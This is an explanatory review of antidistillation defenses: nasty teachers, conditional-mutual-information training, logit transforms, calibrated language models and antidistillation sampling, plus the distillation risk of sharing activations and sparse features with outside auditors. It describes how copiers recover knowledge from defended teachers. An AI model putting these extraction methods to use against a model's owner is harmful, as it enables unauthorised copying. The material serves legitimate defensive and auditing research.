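# Antidistillation defenses and their use on model activations and features shown to outside researchers

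## What a student can learn from outputs, activations and features

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, on what another model, the teacher, produces. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A competitor can do the same to a model it does not own if it can query that model often enough. An antidistillation defense changes what the teacher produces so that a student learns little from it while ordinary users still get good service.

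Nearly all antidistillation defenses are designed to protect the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers or the text it generates. Outside researchers who study how a model works often want the numbers it computes internally instead. How a student model learns from each kind of material determines whether existing defenses could also protect those numbers, and how much that would hinder research.

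### Output probabilities

A classifier ends in a list of raw scores, one for each class, which the field calls logits. A function named the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, added a temperature $T$ that divides the logits first. At $T=1$ the probabilities are the usual ones; a higher $T$ flattens them, so that the small probabilities of wrong answers grow large enough to influence training. The student computes its own softened probabilities at the same temperature, and training shrinks the gap between the two sets. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, write that gap as a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

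$$L_{\text{prob}} = \sum_j p_j^{t}\,\log\frac{p_j^{t}}{p_j^{s}}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, and $t$ and $s$ mark the teacher and student. The loss is zero only when the two distributions match.

The probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers carry information about how it generalizes. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a BMW, which a good classifier gives a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors, while a smaller network trained the ordinary way without regularization made 146. When the small network was trained as a student that also had to match the large network's softened probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training data, and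 after they corrected a single bias term, it still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. MNIST is an easy task, but the method also worked in speech recognition, where one student kept more than 80% of the gain in frame accuracy that came from averaging ten models.

Much of the information a student can learn from a classifier's outputs is in the ratios between very small probabilities, and these ratios hardly affect which answer ranks first. The classifier's owner can therefore distort them without changing the top answer. The result is called a nasty teacher, a classifier that stays accurate while its probabilities mislead students.

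### Generated text

Most commercial language models return text and little else. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked out how to distil from text alone, for machine translation. Ideally the student would match the probability the teacher gives to every possible sentence, but the number of sentences grows exponentially with length. They replaced the whole distribution with one high-scoring sentence per input and trained the student on that. The current form of the loss, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, state it, is

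$$L_{\text{text}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^t)}\left[\log q_\theta(y^t \mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y^t$ the teacher's answer, and $q_\theta(y^t \mid x)$ the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, gives to that answer. This is ordinary fine-tuning, with the teacher's answers in the place of human-written ones.

A student can learn a lot from a teacher's output sentences, even though they seem to leave out most of the information in the teacher's probability distribution. In Kim and Rush's German–English experiments, the chosen sentence held on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality.

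In plain imitation, the student learns from good answers but never from its own mistakes, and later work has tried to fix this. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, train a second network to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and reward the student for answers that the network classifies as the teacher's. They report that a student with 14 billion parameters became comparable to its teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, on one automatic evaluation of chat answers. Chen and colleagues do without the second network. They collect the student's answers once before training, then train the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. Their method matched or beat the best earlier methods in 15 of 16 settings, and trained ten times faster than the version with two networks.

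"Comparable" should be read with care because a language model did the grading, and it graded conversation. A student can match a teacher's chat manner without matching its performance on long programming tasks. Still, a student can clearly be distilled from a teacher whose developer releases only text. As Chen and colleagues point out, releasing only text rules out every method that needs the teacher's probabilities or internal representations.

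### Hidden layers

A deep network computes in layers, each of which takes in numbers and outputs new ones. An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one input position. In a language model, each position holds a token, which is a word or part of one, and the vector often has several thousand entries.

Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, turned activations into training material. They picked one layer of the teacher and one of the student, and minimized the squared error between them:

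$$L_{\text{hidden}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\left\lVert u(x) - r\big(v(x)\big) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $u(x)$ is the teacher's activation for input $x$, $v(x)$ is the student's, and $r$ is a projection trained along with the student. The projection is there because the student's layer is usually narrower than the teacher's. It also lets the student arrange its activations differently from the teacher, as long as some mapping leads from one arrangement to the other.

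Romero and colleagues' main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The teacher had about 9 million parameters and reached 90.18% accuracy. The student was thinner and much deeper, had about 2.5 million parameters, and reached 91.61%. In the first stage of training, the student's eleventh layer learned to predict the activations of the teacher's second layer. In the second stage, the whole student trained on the true labels and the teacher's softened probabilities. When the first stage used the true labels instead, the deep student failed to learn, so the teacher's activations supplied something the labels could not. The student's lead over its teacher can't be credited to the activations alone, because the student also had more layers and trained on the true labels.

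The advantage of matching hidden layers is harder to see in language models. Yang and colleagues tabulate students of BERT, an early language model, and its relatives. Students that matched hidden layers kept 92% to 99% of the teacher's score, while those that matched only output scores kept 92% to about 100%. The students differ in size and tasks, so the table cannot rank the two approaches, but it doesn't support the idea that activations are always more useful than outputs. *Knowledge Distillation* (Gou, Yu and colleagues, 2020) lists the choice of which layers to pair as an open problem, and a student with poorly paired layers makes poor use of the activations.

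An activation takes up far more bits than an output token, by a rough calculation that is not a published result. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while one activation of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits. Much of that may be redundant or useless to a student, so the ratio is an upper limit on the extra information and does not measure how much a student would gain.

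### The researcher's tools

A single entry of an activation rarely means anything by itself, because models tend to spread a concept over many entries and to reuse each entry for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo this mixing. It turns an activation $a$ into a much longer vector $f$ and then rebuilds the activation from it:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = W_d f + b_d$$

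ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to bring the rebuilt activation $\hat a$ close to $a$, though the match is never exact. It also penalizes nonzero entries in $f$, so that nearly all entries are zero on any one input. The few nonzero entries are the sparse features. Researchers read the passages on which a feature is strongest and give it a label such as "legal language" or "flattery", which is a hypothesis about the feature.

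Anyone who has the feature values and the decoder ($W_d$ and $b_d$) can use the second formula to compute $\hat a$, so releasing features with their decoder amounts to releasing approximate activations. A student's owner could then use $\hat a$ in place of $u(x)$ in the hidden-layer loss. These conclusions are derived from the definitions, not from an experiment. Without the decoder, the student can still learn to predict the feature values $f$ directly.

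A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from activations. A researcher collects activations for, say, true and false statements, and fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the sign of $w \cdot a + b$ for an activation $a$ separates the two groups. High accuracy on new statements shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

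Steering vectors help answer that second question. A steering vector is a direction $v$ that a researcher adds to the activation while the model runs, so that $a$ becomes $a + \alpha v$, with $\alpha$ setting the strength. Researchers often compute $v$ by taking the average activation on one set of prompts and subtracting the average on a contrasting set. If adding the vector changes the model's behavior in the expected way, the direction has a causal role. Unlike probing, which requires only a copy of the activations, steering requires the ability to change them while the model runs.

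### What outside evaluators get to see

Companies increasingly let outside evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts their access into levels. Black-box access lets an evaluator send queries and read the outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as logits and some activations, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access lets the evaluator see and change all the activations and use gradients, which determine how training adjusts a model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws the boundary differently and counts access to activations as white-box.

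Evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so a clean result from queries may only mean that nobody found the right one. This is the argument for giving them access to a model's internals. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviors set off by a particular trigger. An evaluator with white-box access can change the activations directly to bring out behavior that no tested prompt produced, or look for internal representations of concepts such as lying. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, treat black-box sampling as the minimum for an audit and expect stronger assurance to require logits, weights, activations or the ability to modify the model.

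Both 2026 papers also describe the risks to companies. According to Charnock and colleagues, the log-probabilities available through grey-box access can reveal architectural details such as the width of the hidden layers. Activations and gradients make reverse engineering easier still, and might let an evaluator recover internal parameters, embedding layers or even weights. An evaluator who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Brundage and colleagues list leaks, theft and sabotage as risks. Neither group concludes that access should stay shallow, and both propose secure working environments and non-disclosure agreements to limit the risks.

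Distillation is harder to notice than the theft of a model's weights. The student's owner doesn't need to recover any of the model's parameters, and can train the student on records that the evaluator obtained with permission.

### Two demands on a defense

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three rival laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models. It argues that distillation gives competitors powerful capabilities at a fraction of the time and cost of independent development, that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that the practice undercuts American export controls. The figures and attributions are Anthropic's own, and it has a commercial interest in the matter. Its response bears directly on research access, because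 it says it has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes people most often exploit to set up fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic's listed responses include safeguards that should make outputs less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". Every defense must ensure that a student trained on the altered output learns less than one trained on the original, and that legitimate users lose little. The strongest possible result is a student no better than one that never saw the teacher.

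An output defense, which alters probabilities or text, has some room to hinder a student model while still serving customers. A customer who wants a label or a working paragraph doesn't need the exact ratio between two tiny probabilities, but a student can learn from it. A representation defense has less room when the user is an interpretability researcher, because it alters the vectors $u(x)$ that the researcher studies. The student's owner fits a projection to $u(x)$ and the researcher fits a probe to it, so a distortion large enough to spoil the projection may well spoil the probe. The resulting loss of accuracy, validity or reproducibility in the research is the interpretability cost.

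## Training a classifier whose probabilities mislead students

*Undistillable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the nasty teacher, a classifier trained so that a student imitating its probabilities should end up less accurate than if it had trained without a teacher. This was meant to let a company publish the classifier's full probabilities without giving rivals useful training material.

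### Two networks, one of them frozen

The owner first trains a network in the ordinary way and freezes it. A second network, usually with the same architecture, then trains on the same images with a two-part loss:

$$L_{\text{nasty}} = \mathrm{CE}(p^{n}, y) \;-\; \omega\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{n}_{T}\,\Vert\,p^{0}_{T}\big)$$

Here $p^n$ are the second network's probabilities, $p^0$ are the frozen network's, and the subscript $T$ marks probabilities softened by the temperature. The first term is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the second network gives to the true label $y$, and it keeps that network accurate. The second term is the KL divergence between the two networks' probabilities. Because it is subtracted, training pushes the second network's probabilities away from the frozen network's. The weight $\omega$ sets the strength of this push, and Ma and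 colleagues used values from 0.004 to 0.01, depending on the dataset.

The second network can satisfy both parts of the objective by changing how it divides the small share of probability given to the wrong classes. This division hardly affects the cross-entropy, but it largely determines the divergence at a high temperature. The owner publishes the second network and keeps the first private.

An invented example with four classes shows the effect. The image is a cat, and $T=4$, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

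| | Cat | Dog | Horse | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal logits | 8 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Normal probabilities, $T=1$ | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.0006% |
| Normal probabilities, $T=4$ | 64.4% | 23.7% | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| Nasty logits | 8 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Nasty probabilities, $T=1$ | 98.2% | 0.0006% | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| Nasty probabilities, $T=4$ | 64.4% | 3.2% | 8.7% | 23.7% |

The nasty network has swapped the probabilities of dog and truck. A customer who reads only the top label sees no difference, and the cross-entropy is 0.018 in both cases. The divergence between the softened rows is 0.41, so with $\omega = 0.004$ the second part of the loss is $0.004 \times 16 \times 0.41 = 0.026$. The total loss is 0.018 for the normal outputs and −0.008 for the nasty ones, so training pushes the network toward the swap. A student that matches the last row learns that this cat is about seven times as likely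 to be a truck as a dog.

The cross-entropy also limits the distortion. If the truck logit rises from 4 to 7, the divergence nearly doubles to 0.81, but the cross-entropy jumps to 0.31 and the total loss rises to 0.26.

Actual nasty teachers behave much like this. On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues found that a normal network's softened outputs had a single peak, while the nasty network's had several, sometimes for unrelated classes such as bird and dog.

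### What happened to the students

Ma and colleagues trained students on the teacher's softened probabilities and the true labels, giving the teacher's probabilities 90% of the weight. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set. The table shows selected student accuracies in percent. ResNet-18 and ResNeXt-29 are standard image networks, and MobileNetV2 is a light one designed for phones.

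| Dataset | Teacher | Student | No teacher | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Small CNN | 86.64 | 87.75 | 82.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 95.13 | 95.39 | 93.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 77.44 | 79.03 | 74.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | 69.12 | 73.11 | 3.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNeXt-29 | MobileNetV2 | 69.12 | 72.43 | 1.55 |
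| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 58.73 | 61.45 | 44.73 |

Every student of a nasty teacher did worse than the same network trained without a teacher. A MobileNetV2 student's accuracy fell almost to the 1% expected from guessing on CIFAR-100, while a ResNet-18 student lost less than three percentage points. Ma and colleagues attributed this difference to small networks relying more on the teacher's guidance.

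The training also lowered the teachers' own accuracy. The paper's introduction puts the gap between nasty and normal teachers at less than 1%. The ResNet-18 teacher fell only from 95.13% to 94.56% on CIFAR-10, but the ResNeXt-29 teacher lost 1.59 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.60 on Tiny-ImageNet.

The defense still harmed students when Ma and colleagues changed the student's temperature or gave it only a fraction of the training images. Students did better when they put less weight on the teacher's probabilities. Ma and colleagues reply that such students also gain less from distillation, so the teacher's owner loses little. That is a fair point, but a cautious student can still avoid the collapse.

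In another experiment, the student had no real training images and learned from the teacher's responses to synthetic images made by a generator. It reached 92.49% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a normal teacher and 86.15% with a nasty one. Someone with no data can therefore still copy a useful model from a nasty teacher, because the teacher's top answers are still correct.

### Students that recovered

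Kundu, Sun and colleagues (2021) published the first rebuttal within months, in *Analyzing the Confidentiality of Undistillable Teachers in Knowledge Distillation*. They built students in which the teacher's probabilities had less influence over the network as a whole. On CIFAR-100, this raised the accuracy of a MobileNetV2 student of a nasty ResNet-18 from 7.13% to 66.62%. The same network reached 69.24% without a teacher.

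So the student had recovered from the teacher's misleading probabilities but had gained nothing from the teacher. Some other students did score higher than they would have without a teacher. On Tiny-ImageNet, a ResNet-18 student reached 65.76% accuracy, compared with 63.07% when trained alone. But Kundu and colleagues also had each student learn from its own final outputs, which can raise accuracy without any outside teacher, so the nasty teacher may have contributed nothing to these gains.

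They also found that the false relations pass from one student to the next. A ResNet-18 student of a nasty ResNet-50 reached 72.47% on CIFAR-100, and a second ResNet-18 taught by that student reached only 70.99%, against a baseline of 77.55%. A copier therefore can't remove the false relations simply by training another ordinary student from the first.

In *Distilling the Undistillable*, Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022) kept the student's architecture and worked on the teacher's outputs. They report increasing what students learn from a nasty teacher by up to 68.63%. This is their largest gain over an ordinary student of the same teacher, not the share of the teacher's knowledge that a student recovers.

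Their explanation of why a student could still recover information is more useful than the headline number. Nasty training raises a few wrong classes almost to the level of the right one and pushes others close to zero. A student trained directly on these outputs learns the false peaks and misses the rest. But the scores of the low-scoring classes still differ, and these differences preserve some of the original relations between classes. In the cat example, the truck peak overshadows the dog and horse scores but doesn't erase them.

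A second reason follows from the definition of the training loss, not from an experiment. The loss rewards the nasty teacher for differing from one frozen network but includes no penalty for being informative. In the four-class example, a student's owner who knew about the swap could read the true relations directly from the nasty teacher's outputs.

Jandial and colleagues also set out two tests that are easy to confuse. A copier succeeds if the student does better with the teacher than without it. A method counts as a defense if the student does worse than it would have done with an undefended teacher. A defended teacher can pass the second test and still be worth copying. A student's collapse to 1.55% protects the owner no better than a fall to the no-teacher baseline would, because anyone with a labelled test set would notice the collapse and train the student without the teacher.

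### A stricter meaning of "undistillable"

Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025) use that baseline to formally define distillability in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, following a definition two of them had introduced the year before. A teacher is distillable with respect to a student if at least one method of learning from its outputs makes that student more accurate than the same network trained alone with label smoothing. It is undistillable if no method does this for any student.

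Label smoothing, a common training aid, takes a little probability away from the true label and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With four classes and a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target for a cat becomes 92.5% cat and 2.5% for each of the others. Ye and colleagues chose label smoothing as the baseline because distillation turns into it as the temperature goes to infinity, so a useful teacher should at least match it. They add that nobody has a reason to copy a teacher that cannot beat label smoothing, since label smoothing requires no teacher.

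The definition covers every possible distillation method, so an experiment can show that a teacher fails to meet it but can never prove that a teacher does. The definition also assumes that the copier has labelled data. Someone with only unlabelled photographs cannot train the baseline network, but could still benefit from the top answers of a teacher that meets the definition.

Ye and colleagues look for protection in the variation between images of the same class. If one cat photograph gets some probability of being a dog and another gets some of being a truck, a student learns something about each photograph beyond the label. If every cat gets identical probabilities, the student learns nothing that a smoothed label would not supply. They measure the variation with conditional mutual information (CMI):

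$$I(X;\hat Y\mid Y)=\mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(q_X\,\Vert\,s_Y\big)\right]$$

$X$ is the image, $Y$ is its true label, and $\hat Y$ is the label the teacher predicts. $q_X$ is the teacher's probability vector for the image, and $s_Y$ is the average of those vectors over all images with the same true label. The CMI is zero when every image's vector equals its class average.

The cat example shows how this differs from nasty training. Suppose the normal network gives one cat the softened probabilities (64.4%, 23.7%, 8.7%, 3.2%) and a second cat, photographed in a van, (64.4%, 3.2%, 8.7%, 23.7%). Their average gives 13.4% each to dog and truck, and the CMI over the two photographs is 0.088. A nasty teacher that swaps the dog and truck probabilities for both cats leaves the CMI unchanged, because it moves the information without removing any. A teacher that gave both cats the average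 would have a CMI of zero.

A student's owner can change the temperature after receiving the probabilities, by raising each one to a power $\alpha = 1/T$ and rescaling, and can pick a different power for each class. Low variation at one temperature is therefore not enough. Ye and colleagues train against the worst case:

$$\min_\theta\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(q_X, Y)\big] + \lambda \max_{\alpha}\, I\big(X;\hat Y^{\alpha[Y]}\mid Y\big)\Big\}$$

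The inner maximum picks, for each class, the power that exposes the most variation. The outer minimum adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce that variation while keeping its predicted labels correct. Since an exact maximum is hard to compute, the method samples many powers and takes an average dominated by the largest values. Training alternates between updating the class averages and updating the weights.

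### How much the new training adds

Ye and colleagues compared their CMI-minimized teachers with seven alternatives, including nasty teachers, on the image datasets CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. They attacked the teachers with up to seven distillation methods, four of which they chose as attacks on protected models. In every pairing they tested, at least one method used the nasty teacher to train a student that outperformed one trained with label smoothing, but no method did so with a CMI-minimized teacher.

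The margins are tiny. On CIFAR-100, the best student of a nasty ResNet-50 reached 79.26% and the best student of a CMI-minimized ResNet-50 reached 78.64%, compared with 78.76% for label smoothing. Across all the pairings, the best student of a CMI-minimized teacher fell short of label smoothing by less than 0.3 points, and once by 0.03. A change of random seed might therefore change whether a teacher counts as distillable. However, picking the best of seven noisy results makes the test harder to pass, which counts in the new method's favour.

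The CMI-minimized ResNet-50 teacher scored 78.72% on CIFAR-100, slightly below the smaller ResNet-18 trained alone with label smoothing. This made CIFAR-100 an easy test for the defense, because a copier had almost nothing to gain from that teacher, whatever its outputs looked like. The ImageNet test is stronger evidence, because the teacher led the ResNet-18 student by nearly three points and the student still didn't benefit.

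Unlike nasty training, the method did not reduce the teacher's accuracy. The CMI-minimized ResNet-50 scored 0.91 points higher on CIFAR-100 than an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. Customers do lose detail in the probabilities, because a teacher that outputs nearly the same vector for every cat doesn't show which cats were hard to classify.

Other theoretical work uses the word differently, to describe limits on how closely a student can match its teacher. *Un-Distillable LLMs via Entropy-Perturbed Logits* derives a lower bound on the error of any student trained on obscured logits, and finds that the distillation loss grows at least as fast as the square of the obfuscation strength. *Fundamental Limits of Language Model Distillation under Stochastic Output Perturbations* derives lower bounds for students that make a finite number of queries and receive randomly altered answers. These limits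 are useful, but a student that matches its teacher poorly may still do better on a task than it would have done without the teacher.

### From classifiers to language-model logits

*Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the CMI idea to language models, which are also classifiers in the sense that they choose the next token from a fixed vocabulary. Here $X$ is the text so far, $Y$ is the correct next token, and $Z$ is the teacher's logits. The method leaves the model unchanged and multiplies its logits by a learned matrix $M$ before anyone sees them, so that $Z' = MZ$.

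They prove that this step can never increase the CMI:

$$I(X;Z\mid Y)\ \ge\ I(X;Z'\mid Y)$$

The proof relies on the fact that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. To save computation, Fang and colleagues build $M$ as the identity matrix plus a correction of rank 32, and almost every matrix of that form is invertible. When $M$ is invertible, the original logits can be recovered from the altered ones, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that any information has been removed.

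The protection has to come from training the matrix. Fang and colleagues split the CMI into two terms, $I(X;Z) - I(Z;Y)$, so lowering it means making the logits less informative about the input and more informative about the correct token. Cross-entropy handles the second aim. Nobody can compute the first term for a large language model, so Fang and colleagues replace it with its effect on a surrogate student. They calculate the directions in which the original and altered logits would each push the surrogate's parameters, and train the matrix to widen the angle between them. By the end of training, the angle was about 101 degrees.

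The main teacher was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. GSM8K tests school mathematics, MMLU tests general knowledge, and MATH-500 tests harder mathematics. The table shows students trained with both the standard distillation loss and the true answers.

| Test | Student | Answers only | Original logits | Altered logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-3B | 68.39% | 73.09% | 71.65% |
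| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.83% | 62.85% | 58.53% |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.62% | 55.28% | 53.95% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-3B | 49.40% | 50.80% | 44.00% |

The altered logits made every student worse than the original logits did. Results were mixed on the stricter test of whether students did worse than they would have by training on answers alone. On GSM8K, the 3B student scored more than three points higher than its answers-only version, and it also stayed ahead under the three other distillation methods. Ye and colleagues would call that teacher distillable, unless label smoothing closed the gap. On MATH-500, all the students fell below the answers-only level, but the teacher's own score dropped from 53.8% to 50.4%. Fang and colleagues call that drop marginal, though a paying customer might disagree.

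The four distillation methods differ in how they measure the gap between teacher and student, and none is designed to undo a defense. The matrix probably leaves most of the information in place, so it would be more important to test a student designed to recover it.

### Calibrating a language model against distillation

Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, change the language model itself. They first studied why distillation often fails even without a defense, and found that teacher models judge students' work unreliably. On one set of mathematics problems, Google's Gemma-3-12B ranked a student's wrong solution above a correct one for 22.8% of the prompts. On a hard knowledge test, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B did so for 59.7%. If such errors make distillation fail, a model's owner could try to cause them deliberately to prevent it.

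Their method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score has three parts:

$$J=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[R_{\text{task}}(s)-\beta\,D(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)+\eta\,D(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_C)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the teacher being trained, and $s$ is an answer it writes. $R_{\text{task}}$ rewards correct answers, and the second term keeps the teacher close to the original model, $\pi_0$. The third term compares the teacher with a small model, $\pi_C$, that stands in for the student. A positive $\eta$ pushes the teacher away from the small model, which should make it undistillable, while a negative $\eta$ pulls it closer, which should make it a better teacher than $\pi_0$.

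The positive setting closely resembles nasty training, because both train a model to be correct while rewarding it for diverging from another model. The nasty teacher diverges from its own twin, whereas the calibrated model diverges from a likely student. The score needs only the total probability that each model gives to a whole answer, so the two models can divide text into tokens differently.

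Zhan and colleagues calibrated Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, then distilled them into Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B. On level 4 of the BigMath problem set, Gemma-3-4B solved 41.3% of problems before any training, 48.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and up to 49.5% after standard distillation, but only 16.5% after distillation from the undistillable teacher. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 52.6% to 21.5%. The losses extended to general knowledge, with Gemma-3-4B dropping from 68.9% to 27.6% on a test of common sense. With $\eta$ negative, Gemma-3-4B rose to 52.3% on BigMath and Qwen3-1.7B to 61.5%.

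Some students failed by confidently stating false facts, and some by repeating phrases until the answer became incoherent. Others reached the right result, began to check it and switched to a wrong one. When the teacher continued from the same unfinished answers, it kept the correct result 89% to 95% of the time, which suggests that instability introduced by distillation caused the errors rather than a lack of knowledge.

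It is less clear how the method harms students than that it does. Calibration raised Gemma's preference for wrong solutions on the BigMath problems from 22.8% to 38.5%, and Qwen's from 36.3% to 46.3%. But the average token-level divergence between Qwen3-8B and its student, which the method was supposed to increase, barely changed, going from 0.208 to 0.207.

The undistillable teachers scored about as well as the originals, or better, on the tasks used in calibration. That comparison favors them because they had received extra training on those tasks. When Zhan and colleagues calibrated on mathematics alone and tested other subjects, Qwen3-8B scored 48.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 65.5% for the original model. Gemma-3-12B showed no such drop on that test. A teacher calibrated on a few subjects may therefore lose quality on others.

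The students in these experiments trained on the teacher's token probabilities, which a copier who sees only text would not have. The main experiments also did not include a student whose owner responds to the defense by filtering, reweighting or adding to its training. The students ended far below their own starting points, so an owner who tested them during training would see the harm and could go back to the untouched model. It is not yet known whether the owner could also extract something useful from the calibrated teacher, as Jandial and colleagues did from the nasty teacher.

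## Altering generated text so that students learn less from it

When a language model returns only text, a defense has to alter that text. A reasoning model's text can include a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working it writes before its final answer, and students learn a great deal from these traces. Companies often hide the trace or replace it with a short summary, which makes the model harder to copy but also stops users from checking the working.

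In *Antidistillation Sampling* (ADS), Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed showing the whole trace but choosing tokens that remain likely under the teacher and are estimated to make a student trained on them perform worse.

### From one training step to a sampling rule

The defender doesn't know which student a copier will train, so ADS uses a proxy student, a model with parameters $\theta_P$ that the defender owns. The defender also chooses a downstream loss $\ell$, which measures how badly the proxy does on a task the defender wants to protect. For $\ell$, Savani and colleagues used the negative log-probability that the proxy assigns to a held-out set of the teacher's traces.

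Suppose the proxy trains on a single token $x$, which the teacher wrote after the text $c$. One step of gradient descent, with step size $\eta$, changes the proxy's parameters and its downstream loss:

$$\theta_P^{+} = \theta_P + \eta\,\nabla \log p(x\mid c;\theta_P), \qquad \Delta(x) = \ell(\theta_P^{+}) - \ell(\theta_P)$$

If $\Delta(x)$ is positive, training on the token makes the proxy worse at the task. The defender wants tokens with a large $\Delta$, but computing $\Delta$ directly would take a separate gradient and a separate evaluation of $\ell$ for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text.

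Savani and colleagues avoid this cost in two moves. As the step size shrinks, the change in the loss becomes an inner product of two gradients:

$$\lim_{\eta\to 0}\frac{\Delta(x)}{\eta} = \big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta_P),\ \nabla \log p(x\mid c;\theta_P)\big\rangle$$

The first gradient, $g=\nabla\ell(\theta_P)$, is the same for every token, so the defender computes it once and stores it. The second move uses the symmetry of the inner product. The same number is also the rate at which the token's log-probability changes when the proxy's parameters move in the direction $g$. The defender can estimate this rate from two copies of the proxy, one shifted slightly along $g$ and the other slightly against it:

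$$\hat\Delta(x) = \frac{\log p(x\mid c;\theta_P+\epsilon g) - \log p(x\mid c;\theta_P-\epsilon g)}{2\epsilon}$$

Running each copy once gives log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which are enough to compute $\hat\Delta$ for every token. Moving along $g$ raises the downstream loss, so the first copy is a slightly worse proxy and the second a slightly better one. A token gets a high score when the worse copy gives it a higher probability than the better copy does. The printed algorithm instead compares the worse copy with the unshifted proxy, which has the same limit but approximates it less accurately.

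The defender then adds the scores to the teacher's log-probabilities and draws the next token from the result:

$$x \sim \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{\log p(x\mid c;\theta_T)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(x)\right)$$

Here $\theta_T$ are the teacher's parameters, $\tau$ is the sampling temperature, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defense, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

In this invented example, the teacher has finished one line of a calculation and can start the next with "So", "Next" or the nonsensical "Fiber". The temperature is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01.

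| | So | Next | Fiber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 60.0% | 38.0% | 2.0% |
| Worse proxy | 53.0% | 45.8% | 1.2% |
| Better proxy | 55.0% | 44.0% | 1.0% |
| $\hat\Delta$ | −1.85 | 2.00 | 9.12 |
| ADS, $\lambda=0.2$ | 37.5% | 51.3% | 11.2% |
| ADS, $\lambda=0.5$ | 7.5% | 32.5% | 60.0% |

For "Next", the score is $\ln(0.458/0.440)/0.02 = 2.00$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the teacher's probability of 38% is multiplied by $e^{0.4}$ and becomes 51.3% after rescaling. "Next" overtakes "So", which does the reader no harm. But "Fiber" has the highest score, because a small absolute change in a tiny probability is a large relative change. At the higher strength, "Fiber" becomes the most likely token.

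### Teacher accuracy against student accuracy

Savani and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. The teacher was itself distilled from a much larger model, and the student came from a different developer, Meta. They tested on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, which consists of competition problems. They used 70% of the training questions to produce traces for the student and the other 30% to compute $g$.

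They mainly compared ADS with raising the sampling temperature, which also makes a teacher's text less predictable and less accurate. On MMLU, the teacher scored 72% and an ordinary student reached up to 52%. The student stayed at about 52% when a higher temperature reduced the teacher's accuracy by 4%, but fell to as low as 40% when ADS reduced it by the same amount. On GSM8K, using ADS to lower the teacher from 90% to 89% brought the student down from 65% to 56%, while the same reduction through temperature did not affect the student.

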